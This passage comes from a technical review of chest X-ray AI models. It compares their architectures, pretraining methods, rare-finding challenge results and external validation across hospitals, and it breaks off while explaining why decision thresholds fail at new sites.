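With masking, a CheXpert image does not train the hernia output, but its fracture label still trains the fracture output and the shared layers. If missing labels counted as negative, every Stanford image would become an example of "no hernia", and the network could reduce its loss by recognising Stanford's images instead of hernias. Masking removes that incentive, but recognising the hospital still helps predict a label when the finding is much more common in one dataset than in another.

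Combining datasets in this way also assumes that a label means the same thing in every dataset. One radiologist may write "infiltration" where a radiologist at another hospital would write "consolidation", and masking does not correct these differences.

### X-Raydar's image network

X-Raydar combines three Inception-v3 networks that process the same image, one each at 299, 512 and 1,024 pixels, according to *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which later tested it alongside nine other models. Inception-v3 is a convolutional design that applies filters of several sizes in parallel and joins their outputs. Each network returns a probability for each of the 37 findings, and the system averages the three probabilities for each finding.

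The image sizes suit different findings. In the standard Inception-v3, the last feature map has 8 by 8 cells for a 299-pixel image and 30 by 30 for a 1,024-pixel image. A rib fracture or small nodule takes up more pixels and more cells at the larger size. At the smaller size, each filter covers more of the chest, which helps in judging the outline of the heart or the volume of the lungs. However, averaging the networks' scores can lower the score for a finding that only one network detects. If the 1,024-pixel network gives a faint nodule 0.7 and the others give it 0.2 and 0.3, the final score is 0.4.

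The developers trained the image network on 1,694,921 labelled images. All the labels came from one report labeller with one taxonomy, so the developers, unlike TorchXRayVision's, did not have to reconcile different label sets. The network accepts only frontal images, even when the study includes a side view.

### Ark+, RAD-DINO, CheXzero and MAVL

A foundation model separates the general task of representing X-rays from that of detecting particular findings. Its main part, an encoder, converts an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Other groups can then train a small classifier on these embeddings, often with far fewer labelled images than they would need to train a whole network. Developers have used different kinds of information to train the encoder.

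Ark+, from Arizona State University, learns from expert labels but does not merge them into one list. It has one shared encoder and a separate output layer for each dataset. Training cycles through the datasets: the encoder learns from one dataset's labels through that dataset's output layer, then moves on to the next. To limit forgetting, the developers keep a second copy of the encoder, called the teacher, whose weights are a moving average of the first copy's:

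teacher ← λ × teacher + (1 − λ) × student,

where λ is close to 1. The loss also penalises the student when its embeddings drift away from the teacher's. "Pneumonia" can thus keep a different meaning for each dataset, as the full title of *Ark+* (2026) suggests when it speaks of "many differently labeled datasets". The disadvantage is that a user may get several scores for pneumonia and must decide which dataset's definition fits the local hospital. According to ASU News' *AI gives a helping hand to X-ray diagnoses* (2025), the team believes that training without expert labels throws away the most valuable information in the data.

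RAD-DINO, from Microsoft, does that. Its developers started with DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on general images, and continued the training on about 838,000 radiology images without labels or reports. The method again uses a student and a teacher, which receive different crops of the same X-ray, and the student learns to produce the same output as the teacher. Some patches are also hidden from the student, which must predict the teacher's representation of them from the rest of the image. Errors in reports can't affect this training, but the finished encoder does not name findings, so a user has to add a classifier and train it on labelled examples. Microsoft's *Model card for RAD-DINO* lists the permissive MIT licence but states that the model is for research and not for clinical practice.

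CheXzero learns from pairs of images and reports in MIMIC-CXR, using a method called CLIP. One encoder processes the image, another processes the text, and training brings the embeddings of matching pairs closer together. If s_ij is the similarity between image i and report j in a batch, the loss for image i is

loss_i = −ln [exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ)],

where τ controls how strongly the loss penalises close mismatches. A second term does the same for each report. Afterwards, a user can test for a finding by comparing the image with two phrases, such as "pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion". The relative similarity gives a score, even if nobody ever labelled an image for that finding. This use of a model on a category without labelled examples is called zero-shot classification.

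A weakness of this approach is that it depends on the reports. If two patients in a batch have nearly identical normal reports, the loss still pushes each image away from the other patient's report. Li and colleagues also warn that generic or incomplete reports can lead an encoder to discard visual details the text does not mention.

MAVL learns from both written descriptions of diseases and labels extracted from MIMIC-CXR reports. Its developers used a large language model to describe each disease by several visual aspects, such as shape and location. A description of pneumothorax might mention a dark area at the edge of the chest, without lung markings, and a thin white line beside it. The network compares the image with each aspect and combines the results. To detect a disease missing from the training labels, a user can supply a new description. This works best if the disease shares visible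 features with those the network was trained on.

The weights of all these models are public, but the models differ in what a user can do with them straight away.

| Model | Image network | Training material | How it names findings | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TorchXRayVision DenseNet | DenseNet-121, 224 pixels | Six public sources with merged labels | 18 fixed outputs | Code and weights |
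| X-Raydar | Three Inception-v3 networks, 299 to 1,024 pixels | NHS images with report-mined labels | 37 fixed outputs | Code, weights and small annotated datasets |
| Ark+ | Swin-Large transformer, 768 pixels | Over 700,000 images with each dataset's own labels | A separate output layer for each dataset | Code and weights |
| RAD-DINO | ViT-B/14 transformer, 518 pixels | About 838,000 images without labels | Only after a user trains a classifier | Weights, for research |
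| CheXzero | ViT-B/32 transformer, 224 pixels | MIMIC-CXR images and reports | Short phrases | Code and weights |
| MAVL | ResNet-50 convolutional network | MIMIC-CXR images, disease descriptions and mined labels | Written descriptions | Code and weights |

### Eight pretrained encoders compared at Emory

Li and colleagues at Emory University measured how much such pretraining helps. They compared six encoders trained on medical images, including Ark+ and RAD-DINO, with two trained on general images. As a baseline, they trained SegFormer, a smaller transformer, from scratch on the same tasks.

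They first froze each encoder and trained only a single linear layer on its embeddings, which tests whether the embeddings already contain the information in a usable form. They then fine-tuned the encoder as well, at a learning rate one-thousandth of the linear layer's. For pneumothorax, they used 4,758 images from the public SIIM-ACR dataset, and for cardiomegaly, 5,000 PA images from their own institution. Half the images in each set showed the finding. They divided the patients into five folds and tested on each in turn, so each run trained on only about 3,000 images. The table gives the median AUROCs.

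| Encoder | Pneumothorax, frozen | Pneumothorax, fine-tuned | Cardiomegaly, frozen | Cardiomegaly, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ark+ | 0.964 | 0.965 | 0.939 | 0.940 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.958 | 0.959 | 0.945 | 0.937 |
| CheXagent | 0.954 | 0.958 | 0.940 | 0.939 |
| RAD-DINO | 0.915 | 0.924 | 0.922 | 0.929 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.913 | 0.916 | 0.932 | 0.933 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.877 | 0.879 | 0.892 | 0.908 |
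| SigLIP2 (general images) | 0.871 | 0.895 | 0.866 | 0.919 |
| DINOv2 (general images) | 0.870 | 0.869 | 0.842 | 0.872 |
| SegFormer (from scratch) | – | 0.887 | – | 0.893 |

Medical pretraining clearly helped, even without text. Ark+ was trained on labels and RAD-DINO on images alone, and both did better than BiomedCLIP, which was trained on 15 million image-text pairs from scientific articles. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method, because the encoders also differ in size, training data and resolution, which is 224 by 224 pixels for BiomedCLIP and 768 by 768 for Ark+.

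SegFormer performed well for a network trained on so few images. None of the frozen encoders differed significantly from it on pneumothorax, and after fine-tuning only Ark+ was significantly better. But these tests had little power. The reported p-values match a test that counts only how many of the five folds improved, which cannot give a value below 0.025. BiomedCLIP's gain of 0.002 from fine-tuning was "significant" by this test. Frozen Ark+'s lead of 0.077 over SegFormer was not significant in the comparison across all models, even though their confidence intervals are far apart. The best encoders probably outperformed SegFormer, while the weaker ones offered little or no advantage.

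The pneumothorax scores may also overstate how well some encoders perform. Li and colleagues acknowledge that CheXagent's pretraining data included the SIIM-ACR dataset. The SIIM-ACR images come from the NIH collection, which was also part of Ark+'s training data. Visible chest tubes also made many cases easier. The cardiomegaly images were private, so those results avoid the overlap with training data. Ark+'s lead over SegFormer on cardiomegaly was smaller, at 0.047 after fine-tuning, but still significant.

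SegFormer did best at tracing the outline of a pneumothorax. Its mean Dice score, which measures overlap with the reference outline (1 is perfect), was 0.478, compared with 0.476 for the best fine-tuned encoder and 0.433 for the best frozen one. An embedding may contain enough detail to detect a pneumothorax but not enough to show exactly where it is.

### Rare findings and the CXR-LT 2026 challenge

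Class weights and pretraining reduce the problem of rare findings but do not solve it. Counting each of 144 hernia images 493 times does not give the network any new examples of hernias. Label errors also do more damage when a finding is rare, because a few false positives can make up half of its positive labels.

*CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition devoted to this problem. ("LT" stands for long-tailed, meaning a few common findings and many rare ones.) Participants trained their systems on 142,928 PadChest images, whose labels for 30 findings were mined from reports, and 21 teams submitted final predictions. The main test set had 1,400 images from the same hospital, with labels that radiologists had reviewed. The organisers ranked the systems by mean average precision (mAP), which estimates AUPRC for each finding and averages the estimates with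 equal weight.

The winning system used ConvNeXtV2, a convolutional network, at 512 pixels and reached an mAP of 0.585 and a mean AUROC of 0.926. Its developers showed the network more images with rare findings and used a loss adjusted for class frequency. Several other teams used an asymmetric loss, which multiplies the loss for an absent finding by p^γ, where p is the network's score for that finding. One team chose γ = 6, which multiplies the loss by one millionth for an easy negative with a score of 0.1 and by about a quarter for a false alarm with a score of 0.8. That team used a DenseNet-121 at 224 pixels and had the lowest mAP of the six systems described, 0.236. A system built on Ark+ came fourth, with an mAP of 0.430. Because the teams differed in almost every component, these results can't show which loss or encoder is best.

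Performance was generally worse on rarer findings. The winner's mAP was 0.734 for findings in more than 10% of images, 0.484 for those in 1–10% and 0.468 for those in 0.1–1%. For even rarer findings it jumped to 0.826, while the runner-up scored 0.328. The jump probably reflects the test set more than the network. When only one image shows a finding, average precision equals 1 divided by that image's rank. The scores for hydropneumothorax (air and fluid together around the lung) fit this pattern. The winner scored 1.000, the Ark+ system 0.167, which corresponds to sixth place, and the runner-up 0.013. Hydropneumothorax and emphysema alone account for about 60% of the winner's lead over the runner-up, so ranking a few images differently could have erased much of that lead.

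The second task covered six findings for which participants could not use labelled training images: enlarged lymph nodes, bulla (an air-filled space in the lung), goitre, infarction, osteopenia (low bone density) and scoliosis. All three systems that Dong and colleagues describe matched images to text. The best used WhyXrayCLIP, a relative of CheXzero, and reached an mAP of 0.432. The system based on CheXzero reached 0.311, and the one based on MedKLIP, a forerunner of MAVL, reached 0.224.

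For comparison with these averages, a random ranking would score about 0.71 on scoliosis, because 71% of the test images showed it, and about 0.17 on average over the six findings. The best system scored well above that level for scoliosis (0.878), bulla (0.640) and goitre (0.617), but only 0.127 for osteopenia and 0.023 for infarction. MedKLIP scored 0.606 for scoliosis, which is worse than a random ranking. A model that can name any finding in words therefore cannot necessarily detect it.

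The test for unseen findings used 305 images from PadChest and 79 from the NIH collection. All three systems had a higher mean average precision (mAP) on the NIH images, although these came from the outside hospital.

| System | mAP, PadChest | mAP, NIH | AUROC, PadChest | AUROC, NIH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on WhyXrayCLIP | 0.436 | 0.514 | 0.767 | 0.840 |
| Based on CheXzero | 0.272 | 0.385 | 0.647 | 0.629 |
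| Based on MedKLIP | 0.241 | 0.258 | 0.560 | 0.525 |

Average precision depends on prevalence, and four of the six findings were more common in the NIH set. Bulla, for example, appeared in 27% of the NIH images and 5% of the PadChest images. AUROC, which does not depend on prevalence, was slightly lower at the NIH for two of the three systems, though with so few images these differences are within the margin of error. The selection of images may also have raised the NIH scores. The organisers started with 159 NIH candidates and kept only those in which two radiologists confirmed a target finding, or in which the two disagreed and a third confirmed one. This probably removed many of the ambiguous cases that make a finding hard to detect in practice. Dong and colleagues therefore call the comparison exploratory and do not conclude that the systems work better at an outside hospital.

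## Accuracy at hospitals outside the training data

Internal validation tests a model on new patients from the hospitals that supplied its training data. External validation tests it on patients from other hospitals, which is closer to how a hospital would use a downloaded model. The patients, X-ray machines, image processing and labels usually all change at once, so a lower score at a new hospital is not enough to identify the cause.

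### X-Raydar's three test sets

X-Raydar's six hospitals belong to three NHS trusts in Coventry and Warwickshire, Birmingham, and Leicester. Their archive covers 2006 to 2019 and includes 1,896,034 frontal images. The developers tested the network on three datasets.

| Test set | Examinations | Hospitals | Source of labels | Mean AUROC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-labelled | 103,328 | The six training hospitals | Software reading the reports | 0.919 | 0.039 |
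| Consensus | 1,427 | The six training hospitals | Radiologists reading the images | 0.864 | 0.102 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 252,374 | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | Software reading the reports | 0.842 | 0.074 |

Only MIMIC-CXR comes from a hospital outside the training data. The other two test sets come from the same six hospitals as the training images, so a failure to generalise to a new hospital cannot explain the fall from 0.919 to 0.864.

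Both the labels and the images changed between those sets. For the consensus set, two radiologists annotated each image independently and a third helped to settle disagreements. The mix of images matters because AUROC depends on how obvious the disease is and on what else the patients have. An effusion is easier to detect among healthy chests than among chests with pneumonia or a raised diaphragm. The consensus set was also small. A finding with a prevalence of 0.1% would appear only once or twice in a random sample of 1,427 images, so the scores for rare findings are imprecise. This imprecision probably accounts for some of the larger standard deviation.

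The best comparison for the Boston result is the auto-labelled set, because software supplied the labels for both. That makes the external fall 0.077. Some or all of it could still come from the labels. Let q₊ be the share of positive labels that are correct and q₋ the share of negative labels that are correct. If the errors have nothing to do with what the image shows, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (q₊ + q₋ − 1).

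Suppose a network has a true AUROC of 0.92 at both hospitals, and 99% of the negative labels are correct. The measured AUROC would be 0.89 if 95% of the positive labels were correct, 0.83 if 80% were, and 0.71 if only half were. In Rafferty and Rajan's audit of public labels, two radiologists rejected about half. X-Raydar's lower score in Boston could therefore reflect worse labels, worse performance on the images, or both, and the published averages are not enough to tell which.

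### X-Raydar and the radiologists who wrote the original reports

The developers also used the consensus set to compare X-Raydar's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) with that of the "historic reporters", the clinicians who had read the same X-rays during routine care. X-Raydar was significantly better on 27 of the 37 findings, non-inferior on nine and inferior on one. (Medical Xpress (2023) reported that it was at least as accurate on 35 findings, but 27 and nine add up to 36.) Its mean balanced accuracy was 0.763, an average improvement of 13.3% over the historic reporters. For critical findings the mean was 0.826, an improvement of 5.6%.

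This comparison favours the network in one respect. Radiologists leave irrelevant findings out of their reports, and might not mention a calcified aorta in an 85-year-old with a suspected pneumothorax. The annotators for the consensus set worked through a list of findings, so such an omission counts as a miss.

Suppose 40 of 1,000 images show aortic calcification, and the reporters mention it in 16 of them and never report it when it is absent. Their sensitivity is 0.40, their specificity is 1 and their balanced accuracy is 0.70. A classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.75 scores higher, at 0.75, but few radiologists would want its output because it flags 240 images that have no calcification. The smaller improvement on critical findings fits this explanation, because reporters have good reason to mention a pneumothorax. The developers say X-Raydar performed similarly to the historic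 reporters on pneumothorax, parenchymal opacification, and masses or nodules, which is a more useful summary than the average over all 37 findings.

### Seven networks and four datasets

X-Raydar's developers had one external test set. Rafferty and Rajan ran 84 external tests by training seven convolutional networks on each of four datasets and testing every trained network on the other three. They used six labels: no finding, pneumonia, pneumothorax, cardiomegaly, pleural effusion and lung cancer. They kept only PA images to remove one known source of difference between hospitals. They split each dataset by patient into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

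The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the seven networks, averaged over the six labels.

| Trained on | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | Tested on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | **0.742–0.848** | 0.561–0.696 | 0.475–0.613 | 0.543–0.880 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.498–0.582 | **0.760–0.893** | 0.475–0.741 | 0.485–0.860 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.484–0.538 | 0.506–0.685 | **0.869–0.921** | 0.723–0.895 |
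| PadChest | 0.533–0.646 | 0.480–0.681 | 0.806–0.830 | **0.923–0.944** |

The internal results, in bold, are all well above chance. The external results vary widely, with an AUROC of 0.55 or lower in 32 of the 84 tests and above 0.80 in 15. Networks trained on PadChest did fairly well on ChestX-ray14, and vice versa, but every network not trained on CheXpert did badly on it.

AUPRC fell further. DenseNet161, a larger relative of DenseNet-121, reached 0.822 when trained and tested on PadChest. The same network scored 0.559 on ChestX-ray14, 0.206 on CheXpert and 0.188 on MIMIC-CXR. In each dataset the counts for the six labels add up to roughly the number of images, so the average prevalence is about one in six and a random ranking would have a mean AUPRC of about 0.17. The MIMIC-CXR result is therefore barely better than guessing. Because average prevalence is similar across the datasets,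 these AUPRCs are easier to compare across hospitals than most, although the prevalence of individual findings still differs.

### Why some of these networks fell to chance

An AUROC near 0.5 is surprising because the X-rays came from two US teaching hospitals and covered the same diseases in the same view. Several features of the experiment could have contributed to this result.

Rafferty and Rajan had to merge four sets of labels into one. Besides renaming "lung lesion", they combined "mass" and "nodule" in ChestX-ray14 into lung cancer. Mismatched labels lower external scores, but they cannot explain the worst results. Networks trained on MIMIC-CXR scored only 0.498 to 0.582 on CheXpert, although the two datasets have the same label list, produced by the same labeller.

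To reduce the excess of normal images, the researchers also used one-sided selection, which keeps the rarer classes and discards images from the common class that look redundant or very similar to an image from a rare class. They did this before splitting the data, so it changed the test sets as well as the training sets. Removing borderline cases tends to make a test easier. One-sided selection and the restriction to PA views together left only 14,180 of CheXpert's 224,316 images and just 48 PadChest images with a pneumothorax. A tenth of those is about five images, yet the pneumothorax AUROC that depends on them makes up a sixth of the PadChest average. Small and unusual training sets may well produce fragile networks, but the CheXpert test images could be classified, since networks trained on CheXpert scored up to 0.848 on them.

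Networks with similar designs can perform very differently at another hospital. After training on MIMIC-CXR, from Boston, ResNet101 and ResNeXt101 scored 0.872 and 0.875 on that dataset. On PadChest, from Alicante in Spain, ResNet101 scored 0.860 and ResNeXt101 scored 0.485. Both networks were given the same patients, images and labels, so a general difference between Boston and Alicante cannot account for the gap. The networks must have learned different things from MIMIC-CXR, and only what ResNet101 learned worked on the Spanish data. Rafferty and Rajan trained each network once per dataset, with a single random seed, so repeating the training might change which networks perform well at other hospitals.

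Differences in brightness and contrast are one plausible cause. Five of the seven networks use batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values with averages saved from the training data. If a new hospital's images are systematically brighter, the saved averages no longer match them. The other two, both versions of ConvNeXt, use layer normalisation, which calculates new averages for each image. When the networks trained on MIMIC-CXR were tested on ChestX-ray14, the two ConvNeXts scored 0.708 and 0.741, while the other five scored between 0.475 and 0.505. The networks trained on PadChest do not show the same pattern, so this can be only part of the explanation.

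Researchers could separate these explanations by matching the distribution of grey levels between datasets before testing, repeating the training with several random seeds, and scoring the networks on images that radiologists have relabelled. Until someone does this, the experiment is good evidence that a high internal score does not guarantee a usable external one, but much weaker evidence of how far a carefully prepared model's score would fall.

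### CheXNet in Munich

A test in Germany had a very different outcome. Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, ran an open implementation of CheXNet, trained only on ChestX-ray14, on X-rays from patients at their hospital in Munich. They checked that every image showed bone as white, then used the brightness settings stored in each file to convert the image to the format the network expected.

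One group's 563 upright PA images came from the emergency unit and were also used to measure how much physicians with different training disagree. The reference standard was a majority vote of three board-certified radiologists. Another group was 166 critically ill patients who had a bedside X-ray lying down and a CT scan within 90 minutes of each other, with CT as the reference. The table compares the AUROCs with those in the original CheXNet publication.

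| CheXNet output | Original test, NIH | Munich, upright | Munich, lying down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 0.864 | 0.897 | 0.762 |
| Pneumonia | 0.768 | 0.876 | 0.801 |
| Consolidation | 0.790 | 0.873 | 0.673 |
| Infiltration | 0.735 | 0.737 | 0.825 |
| Nodule | 0.780 | 0.785 | – |
| Mass | 0.868 | 0.750 | – |
| Pneumothorax | 0.889 | 0.719 | – |

On upright images, five of the seven scores were at least as high as the original ones, probably because the tests differed and not because the network read the Munich X-rays better. The original test used labels mined from reports, and random errors in such labels lower the measured AUROC. The Munich labels came from radiologists who had looked at the images. The mix of patients may also have made the task easier. An external score can therefore be higher or lower than an internal one for reasons unrelated to generalisation.

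A high AUROC is more informative when human readers have examined the same patients. CheXNet performed about as well as non-radiology residents, or somewhat better, but not as well as radiology residents. For effusion on upright images, the radiology residents' combined reading had an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.897 for CheXNet and 0.823 for the non-radiology residents. For consolidation suspicious of pneumonia, the figures were 0.939 for the radiology residents, 0.876 for CheXNet's "pneumonia" output and 0.865 for the non-radiology residents.

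CheXNet failed most clearly on pneumothorax, where its AUROC fell from 0.889 to 0.719, while the radiology residents reached 0.964 on the same images. None of these patients had a chest tube, which CheXNet had learned to associate with pneumothorax.

The accuracy of a model's outputs can differ between upright and bedside images within a single hospital. Rudolph and colleagues compared the "pneumonia", "consolidation" and "infiltration" outputs with the same reference, whether the patient had a consolidation suspicious of pneumonia. "Consolidation" was among the best of the three on upright images and the worst on bedside ones, while the reverse was true of "infiltration". (The abstract describes "infiltration" as better on upright images, which contradicts the reported AUROCs.) A hospital that chose an output from the upright results would have picked the wrong one for its intensive care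 unit.

The lower scores on bedside images were only partly due to the network. Radiologists who read these images without the CT scans had an AUROC of 0.710 for effusion, compared with 0.762 for CheXNet, and 0.782 for pneumonia, compared with 0.825 for CheXNet's best output. Neither difference was significant.

### Ten models in six countries

Results from studies of single models are hard to compare because each team chooses its own patients and labels. Xu and colleagues ran several published models, including X-Raydar, on the same images without retraining them. The first version of their paper, from May 2025, covered eight models. A 2026 revision covered ten models and 466,135 images from 12 datasets. Seven datasets are public benchmarks, and the other five are hospital collections from China, Japan and Germany that could not have been in any of the models' training data.

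The revision uses specificity at 95% sensitivity as its main measure. For each model, dataset and finding, the researchers lowered the threshold until the model caught 95% of the positive images, then measured the share of negative images it correctly cleared. This matches one possible use of such models, setting aside normal X-rays so that radiologists can concentrate on the rest. A model that ranks images at random would clear 5% of the negatives.

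The best models, MAVL and its forerunner MedKLIP, correctly cleared 37% of images without a given finding while flagging 95% of images with it. If 100 of 1,000 images showed the finding, a model performing at this level would flag 95 of them and 567 of the other 900, so only 14% of its flags would be correct. It would clear the remaining 338 images, five of which show the finding. Across the findings in the benchmark, the two models' precision (the share of flags that were correct) averaged 18% and 19%.

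Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because Xu and colleagues chose each threshold using the same labelled images on which they measured specificity. A hospital has to choose its threshold before it knows the correct labels for new images, so its sensitivity may turn out well below 95%.

Small abnormalities were the hardest to rule out. Across the nine models that produce continuous scores, mean specificity was 0.34 for findings that affect a large area (such as oedema or an enlarged heart), 0.23 for those confined to a region (such as consolidation) and 0.15 for focal findings (such as nodules and fractures). The three best models had specificities of 0.45 to 0.47 for the large findings and about 0.21 for the focal ones. To use these three models safely to clear X-rays of patients with suspected rib fractures, a hospital would still have to send most of the normal images to a radiologist.

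Most models did worse on the hospital collections than on the public benchmarks. Specificity was lower by 0.15 for TorchXRayVision's DenseNet, 0.13 for MAVL and 0.09 for MedKLIP. Xu and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks overstate how well models perform on unseen data. This is very likely true for the DenseNet, because it was trained on five of the seven public sources, including CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest. Its tests on those five sources were not external, and some of the test images may have been in its training data.

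MAVL's drop is harder to explain by familiarity with the data, because it was trained only on MIMIC-CXR and six of the seven public datasets were as new to it as the hospital collections. Its lower score on the hospital collections must come largely from other differences. Those collections had a different list of findings, and their labels came from different sources. The labels for the largest collection, 215,385 bedside X-rays from Aachen in Germany, came from structured reports by a single routine reader, while those for the 161,175 images from Jinling Hospital in China came from diagnostic fields attached to routine reports. The gap is a reason for hospitals not to rely on benchmark scores, but it does not measure how much accuracy a model loses when it moves to a new hospital.

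The ranking of models also changed from place to place, so a hospital cannot choose a model from an overall ranking alone. In Spain, TorchXRayVision's ResNet came first with a specificity of 0.48, and MAVL came fourth with 0.40. The Spanish dataset, PadChest, was part of the ResNet's training data. *Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) tested report-writing systems at sites across the United States. The system with the best overall results ranked first at several sites but between 17th and 20th at others.

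### Children's X-rays

In the 2025 version of the benchmark, the models had an average AUROC of only 0.57 on children's X-rays. For adults, the abstract gives an average of 0.88 and the main text gives 0.81. The revised article does not resolve this discrepancy because it no longer discusses adults and children separately, although the results released with it are broken down by age.

The fall is large whichever adult figure is used for comparison, and there are good reasons to expect one. Public datasets contain few children. In a healthy infant, the thymus gland can make the upper mediastinum look wide, and the heart can take up more than half the width of the chest. A network trained on adult X-rays may label either as disease. Small children also rarely hold a full breath when asked, so their lungs can look hazy.

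It is less certain how much of the fall comes from age, because children have a different mix of diseases and their images often come from different hospitals with different labels. A fair estimate would compare the same findings in adults and children at the same hospital. Still, an average AUROC of 0.57 does not support using these models on children, and a hospital that runs one automatically should exclude paediatric images unless it has tested the model on them.

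### X-Raydar's scores below chance

X-Raydar had the strangest result in the benchmark. In the 2025 version, its mean AUROC was 0.49 on public data and 0.36 on private data, compared with the 0.842 its developers had measured on MIMIC-CXR. In the revision, its specificity at 95% sensitivity was between 0.05 and 0.07 for focal, regional and large findings, where a random ranking would score 0.05. If the scores of images with and without a finding follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.842 corresponds to a specificity of about 0.41 at that sensitivity, which would have put X-Raydar among the best models in the comparison.

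A network that fails to recognise a disease at a new hospital should produce scores unrelated to the label, with an AUROC close to 0.5. An AUROC of 0.36 means that in 64% of pairs of one image with the finding and one without, the image without it got the higher score. The scores still contain information, but they are inversely related to the label.

An AUROC as low as 0.36 can arise by chance only in a small sample. With 50 positive and 500 negative images, the AUROC of a random ranking has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so 0.36 would be more than three standard deviations below 0.5. Domain shift can also push the AUROC below 0.5 if the network relies on a cue that goes with a disease at one hospital and with its absence at another. It would be unusual for this to happen on average over many findings, so it makes sense to check for a mistake in how the images entered the network or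 how its scores were matched to the labels before blaming generalisation.

The pixel values are an obvious thing to check first. In the 2025 version, Xu and colleagues rescaled images to between −1,024 and 1,024, the range TorchXRayVision's models expect. If X-Raydar's networks expect another range, they would receive values unlike those in their training data. An image with black and white swapped would be even more misleading, because fluid would appear dark, as air normally does.

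The user's code has to attach a finding's name to each of the network's scores, and the benchmark's code may also have attached the names in the wrong order. The 2025 version lists X-Raydar with 45 findings, but the image network has 37. X-Raydar's project page mentions 45 categories for the annotated reports that its developers released. If the benchmark's code had used those 45 names for the 37 outputs, many scores would have gone to the wrong finding. For example, reading a score for "normal anatomy" as a score for effusion would give an AUROC far below 0.5. The wrong number may equally be a harmless error in a table, and the revised version gives 37.

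The revision's appendix shows how Xu and colleagues translated X-Raydar's outputs into the benchmark's labels, and some of their choices would lower its benchmark results. For "lung opacity", they took the higher of its scores for interstitial shadowing and ground-glass opacity and left out consolidation. For "lung lesion", they took the highest of four scores, including those for bullae and for changes at the top of the lung. The appendix also lists outputs such as "bulla" for TorchXRayVision's two networks, which do not have them. The translations can't fully explain X-Raydar's results, because effusion, pneumothorax and cardiomegaly have direct counterparts in its list. Reversing all the scores would turn an AUROC of 0.36 into 0.64, still far below 0.842, so a swap of present and absent is unlikely to be the whole cause.

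Anyone with the published files could test these explanations. MIMIC-CXR is one of the benchmark's datasets, and the results released with the revision cover every model, dataset and finding. If they also show X-Raydar performing close to chance on MIMIC-CXR, two groups have obtained contradictory results with the same network on images from the same hospital, which a difference between British and American patients could not explain. A researcher could also run the benchmark's code on the 979 examinations that X-Raydar's developers released with consensus annotations. These come from the training hospitals, so a low score would suggest a fault in the code. Comparing every output with every label would then reveal a naming error, for example if the output labelled "fracture" predicted effusion very well.

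Xu and colleagues note X-Raydar's low scores in the revision but do not investigate them, and the X-Raydar project page does not mention the benchmark. No correction, reply or other independent test has explained the scores, so their cause is unknown. No independent group has reproduced the developers' external result, but the low scores do not show that X-Raydar fails outside the NHS. A hospital that wants to evaluate X-Raydar should first check that its own installation produces sensible scores on the 979 released examinations before trying it on local patients.

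## Why decision thresholds fail at a new hospital

Most of the external tests described so far compared AUROCs, which measure how well a network ranks images. The flags a clinician sees also depend on the decision threshold. Developers set this threshold using labelled images from their own hospitals, and it can fail at another hospital even when the network ranks images there just as well.

### How developers choose a threshold

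Developers commonly choose a threshold by trying many on a validation set, which is separate from the training images, and keeping the one with the highest F1 score. Chapagai and colleagues did this for each finding on 25 random resamples of their validation images and used the median threshold, so that a few unusual images would not decide the result. Another method is to choose the threshold that maximises Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

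These methods can give very different thresholds, because F1 depends on prevalence and J does not. Suppose a network's logits for a finding are normally distributed with variance 1, with a mean of +1 for images that show the finding and −1 for images that don't. J is highest at a threshold of 0, whatever the prevalence. At the threshold with the best F1, the network catches 70% of cases if 17% of images show the finding, but only 40% if 2% do. When a finding is rare, a low threshold produces so many false alarms that a higher one gives a better F1.

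Developers can also start from the costs of mistakes. If the scores are well-calibrated probabilities, the expected cost is lowest when the software flags every image with a probability above

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If missing a pneumothorax is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.1. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski et al., 2023) recommends setting the threshold from this ratio because the same threshold remains best when prevalence changes, as long as the probabilities are corrected first.

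### A shift in scores that leaves AUROC unchanged

With the two normal distributions above and a threshold of 0, sensitivity and specificity are both 84%, and the AUROC is 0.92. Suppose every logit is 1.5 lower at a new hospital, perhaps because its machines process images differently. The means become −0.5 and −2.5, and the threshold stays at 0.

| Hospital | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
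| Original | 0.92 | 84% | 84% |
| New | 0.92 | 31% | 99% |

The AUROC stays the same because it depends only on how often an image with the finding scores higher than one without it. Both logits have fallen by 1.5, so the same image still scores higher.

Users might not notice the failure either. If 100 of 1,000 images show the finding, the software flags 36 images instead of 227, and precision rises from 37% to 85%. Clinicians would see few flags, most of them correct, while the software missed 69 of the 100 cases. Moving the threshold to −1.5, which means lowering it from 0.5 to 0.18 on the probability scale, would restore the original performance exactly.

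### NIH thresholds at Stanford and in Hanoi

Chapagai and colleagues found this kind of failure in a study designed mainly to test heatmaps. They used NIH validation images to set thresholds for their two ChestX-ray14 networks, a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer. They then applied the thresholds unchanged to three test sets: 21,834 NIH images with labels mined from reports, 720 frontal CheXpert images from Stanford, and 3,000 VinDr-CXR images from Hanoi. Panels of radiologists had labelled the Stanford and Hanoi images.

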